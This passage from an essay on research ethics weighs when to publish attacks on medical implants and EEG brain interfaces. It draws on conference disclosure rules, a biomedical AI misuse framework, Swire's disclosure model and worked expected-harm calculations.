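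For the August 2027 conference, USENIX made the ethics appendix optional, but it strongly encourages authors to include one and still refers them to the 2026 guidelines. Reviewers will continue to assess ethics and can reject a paper on those grounds. The organisers expect most papers to need little ethical analysis and want to save the effort for new or substantial risks, which should include those from attacks on medical implants.

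USENIX Security still requires an open science appendix, in which authors explain how to get the code, data and models behind their paper or why they can't provide them. It accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason to keep material from the public, but asks authors to show the material to reviewers in confidence if possible. Under the 2026 *Submission instructions*, reviewers who found a reason for withholding material insufficient could reject the paper or require the authors to submit the material. A paper lost its acceptance if its authors failed to deliver material they had promised.

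In 2027, a team must explain in writing why it is withholding its attack code, but may not have to explain releasing everything unless a reviewer asks. This seems backwards for attacks on medical devices. An easy fix would be to require the ethics appendix only for papers that describe an attack on a product people depend on.

USENIX also lets authors delay publication. A paper accepted in the first of the two rounds for 2027 would normally appear soon after 14 January, but its authors can ask to keep it private until 11 August. That delay of nearly seven months is long enough to fix a phone app but probably not an implant. The rules also allow authors to post a preprint during review, so a team can publish before anyone has assessed the paper's ethics.

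Machine-learning conferences have put more emphasis on the general effects of research. In 2025, NeurIPS required a checklist covering harmful uses and safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Its advice to authors mentioned restricting access and publishing defences alongside attacks. ICML required a statement on the paper's broader impact, but offered a standard sentence for authors who had nothing particular to report. Neither specifically asked authors whether they had warned a maker. A team that attacks EEG decoders can often submit to either a security or a machine-learning conference, and the two may have quite different expectations about disclosure.

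### A framework for biomedical AI

In November 2024, Artem Trotsyuk, David Magnus and colleagues published a framework for reducing the misuse of AI in biomedical research in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025) explains that the framework grew out of Stanford's ethics reviews of AI projects. Researchers kept asking how to prevent misuse of their technology, and the reviewers wanted something practical to give them. Two Stanford chemists had also called for action in response to the experiment that made a drug-discovery model propose toxic molecules.

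The framework gives three examples of misuse: someone could use a drug-discovery model to design poisons, produce misleading results from synthetic patient data, or turn patient-monitoring sensors into surveillance tools. It recommends that researchers build protections into their models, such as restricted access, checks of the training data for bias, and enough transparency for others to understand how a model works. It also recommends that they review the risks and consult the people affected throughout the project. The framework suggests procedures for stopping a project or a particular user if the risks come to outweigh the benefits.

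A team with an attack on a brain interface could adopt the framework's option to stop and its repeated reviews almost unchanged. Surveillance through patient sensors is also close to what *BrainPhone* did with EEG. The advice on transparency is harder to apply, because openly describing a decoder and its training data helps doctors judge its output but also gives attackers knowledge they can use for a stronger attack. The framework deals mainly with useful technology that someone might later misuse, whereas an attack paper demonstrates the misuse.

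*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* points out that built-in safeguards and model evaluations apply only once a model exists, and favours weighing risks and benefits earlier. It cites a survey of more than 1,100 biological AI models that found safeguards against misuse in fewer than 1.5% of them. Voluntary advice therefore seems unlikely to be enough. Participants at a National Academies workshop on computational biology discussed increasing researchers' obligations with the level of concern. For device attacks, that could mean requiring only a short statement for a study of old recordings, but an outside review before publishing a method that works on implanted patients.

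### Swire's model

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to explain why experts disagree so sharply about secrecy. Computer security specialists like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers learn that loose lips sink ships. Peter Swire, a law professor, argued that each saying is right under certain conditions. The answer depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders:

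| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Secrecy achieves little, as with facts already public | Publish, as with open-source software |
| Helps attackers a lot | Keep secret, as with military plans | Share with selected defenders |

According to Swire, hiding a defence is most useful when the defence is good at stopping a first attack, attacks are rare, attackers learn little from each attempt and do not share what they learn, and defenders can change the defence between attempts. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls Swire's model semi-mathematical because it rates these factors as high or low instead of giving them numbers.

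Secrecy does little to protect most software, because an attacker can try thousands of inputs on a copy at home and post the successful one online. The same is true of an EEG decoder built from public models and recordings. Secrecy is more useful for an implant whose code is private, since an attacker may get only a few attempts and learn little from each. But the maker can't easily change the implant between attacks, so if the secret gets out, that protection is lost for years.

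Dave Aitel (2004) of the security company Immunity objected that Swire had treated computer and physical security as too similar. He pointed out that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not notice when someone breaks into their computer. If tampering with a stimulator is mistaken for a symptom of the disease, the attacker can keep learning from further attempts while the defenders learn nothing.

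Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected to the idea that disclosure must either help or hurt, since supporters of disclosure don't want to reveal every detail. Swire's table is more useful for judging each piece of information than a whole paper. For example, the success rate of an attack on a stimulator might belong in the "publish" box, while the working commands belong in the "keep secret" box or go only to the maker.

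A maker's preference for secrecy is a poor guide to whether a detail should be published. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a sequel to Swire's article, distinguishes security reasons for secrecy from competitive ones. A headset company may refuse to name its algorithm more to protect trade secrets than to keep its customers safe.

### A simple sum

Swire's rankings can't settle a case in which publication helps attackers now and patients later. For that, a rough calculation is useful:

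expected attacks = people exposed × yearly chance of attack per person × years until a fix

"Expected" means the average over many similar situations, so 0.4 expected attacks is roughly a 40% chance of one attack when more than one attack is unlikely. The numbers in the two cases below are invented. In both, publication raises each person's yearly chance of being attacked from 1 to 5 in 100,000.

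In the first case, 5,000 people have an implant that nobody will be able to fix for eight years. If the researchers stay silent, each person's chance of being attacked is 0.00001 per year, and the expected number of attacks is 5,000 × 0.00001 × 8 = 0.4. Publishing raises the yearly chance to 0.00005, so if the fix still takes eight years, the expected number is 5,000 × 0.00005 × 8 = 2. Publishing reduces the expected number of attacks only if it brings the fix in less than 1.6 years, because 5,000 × 0.00005 × 1.6 = 0.4.

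The break-even point doesn't depend on the number of patients or the original chance of attack. If publication makes an attack five times as likely, the fix has to arrive in a fifth of the time to break even. A general warning that only doubled the chance would break even at four years. An implant maker could meet that deadline much more easily, which is a good reason to leave out the method.

In the second case, 50 people use a device in a three-year trial, after which 10,000 customers use it for five years. With silence, the weakness stays in the product:

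(50 × 0.00001 × 3) + (10,000 × 0.00001 × 5) ≈ 0.5

If publishing at the start of the trial leads to a complete fix before launch, only the trial participants are exposed, and the expected number of attacks falls to 50 × 0.00005 × 3 = 0.0075.

But publication might not secure the fix. If the maker ignores the paper and launches anyway, the expected number of attacks rises to about 2.5, so publication has to secure the fix about 80% of the time to do better than silence. If adversarial training blocked only half the attacks after launch, customers could still expect about 1.25 attacks, more than twice as many as with silence. The argument for publishing during trials is therefore much stronger for a missing password check than for an adversarial weakness.

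The comparison also depends on whether the researchers can report privately first. Suppose a private report has a 50% chance of securing the fix before launch and publication has a 90% chance. Both options give about 0.25 expected attacks, because the private report is less likely to work but also less dangerous. If the researchers report privately, wait a year and publish only if the maker has done nothing, expected attacks fall to about 0.13, assuming publication is still 90% likely to work by then.

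### What the sum leaves out

The sum counts every attack the same, whether it makes a speller type the wrong letter or leaves someone with a permanent brain injury. It also doesn't show how attacks are distributed. Two expected attacks could mean a couple of separate incidents or a 1 in 2,500 chance that a corrupted update reaches all 5,000 patients. Most people would consider the second worse, and a maker would need different safeguards against it.

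Alarming patients can do more harm than the attacks. If 2% of the 5,000 patients in the first case had their implants removed after reading about the flaw, 100 people would have surgery. At the complication rate in the Canadian study of replaced defibrillators, about six of them would need another operation, whereas publication without an earlier fix would lead to 1.6 extra attacks. Brain surgery may have a different complication rate, but the comparison shows why the wording of a warning matters.

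Too many warnings can also lead people to ignore them. Shah (2026), in *can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please*, complains that publicity for flaws that are impractical to exploit at scale is tiring defenders, and fears that they will respond more slowly to a real emergency. A hospital that has received several warnings about attacks on stored EEG recordings might overlook one about a stimulator its own patients use. The calculation for any single paper would not include that delay.

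The calculation also leaves out consent. In the second case, publication makes the 50 trial participants' risk five times higher so that future customers will be safer. The total falls, but the participants never agreed to the exchange. Staying silent can also be wrong, as Scenario A illustrates, because patients may have a right to know about a flaw even if the expected number of attacks is zero. Kohno and colleagues warn researchers not to use an ethical framework to justify a decision they have already made, and a sum with adjustable inputs is just as easy to misuse.

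Every input is also uncertain. Nobody has measured the yearly chance of an attack on a brain implant. The break-even calculation doesn't require that number, but it still depends on how much publication multiplies the chance. If publication multiplied it by 20 instead of five, the fix in the first case would have to arrive within about five months instead of 1.6 years.

The chance of attack may also rise without publication. Suppose attackers would find the implant flaw on their own after three years, and the yearly chance would then rise to 5 in 100,000. Silence would lead to 1.4 expected attacks instead of 0.4, and publication would lead to no more than that if it brought the fix within 5.6 years. This kind of assumption becomes more plausible as AI models get better at finding flaws, at least for devices whose software an attacker can obtain. A team could repeat the calculation with several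 guesses about when others will find the flaw, and be wary of any decision that depends on only one of them.
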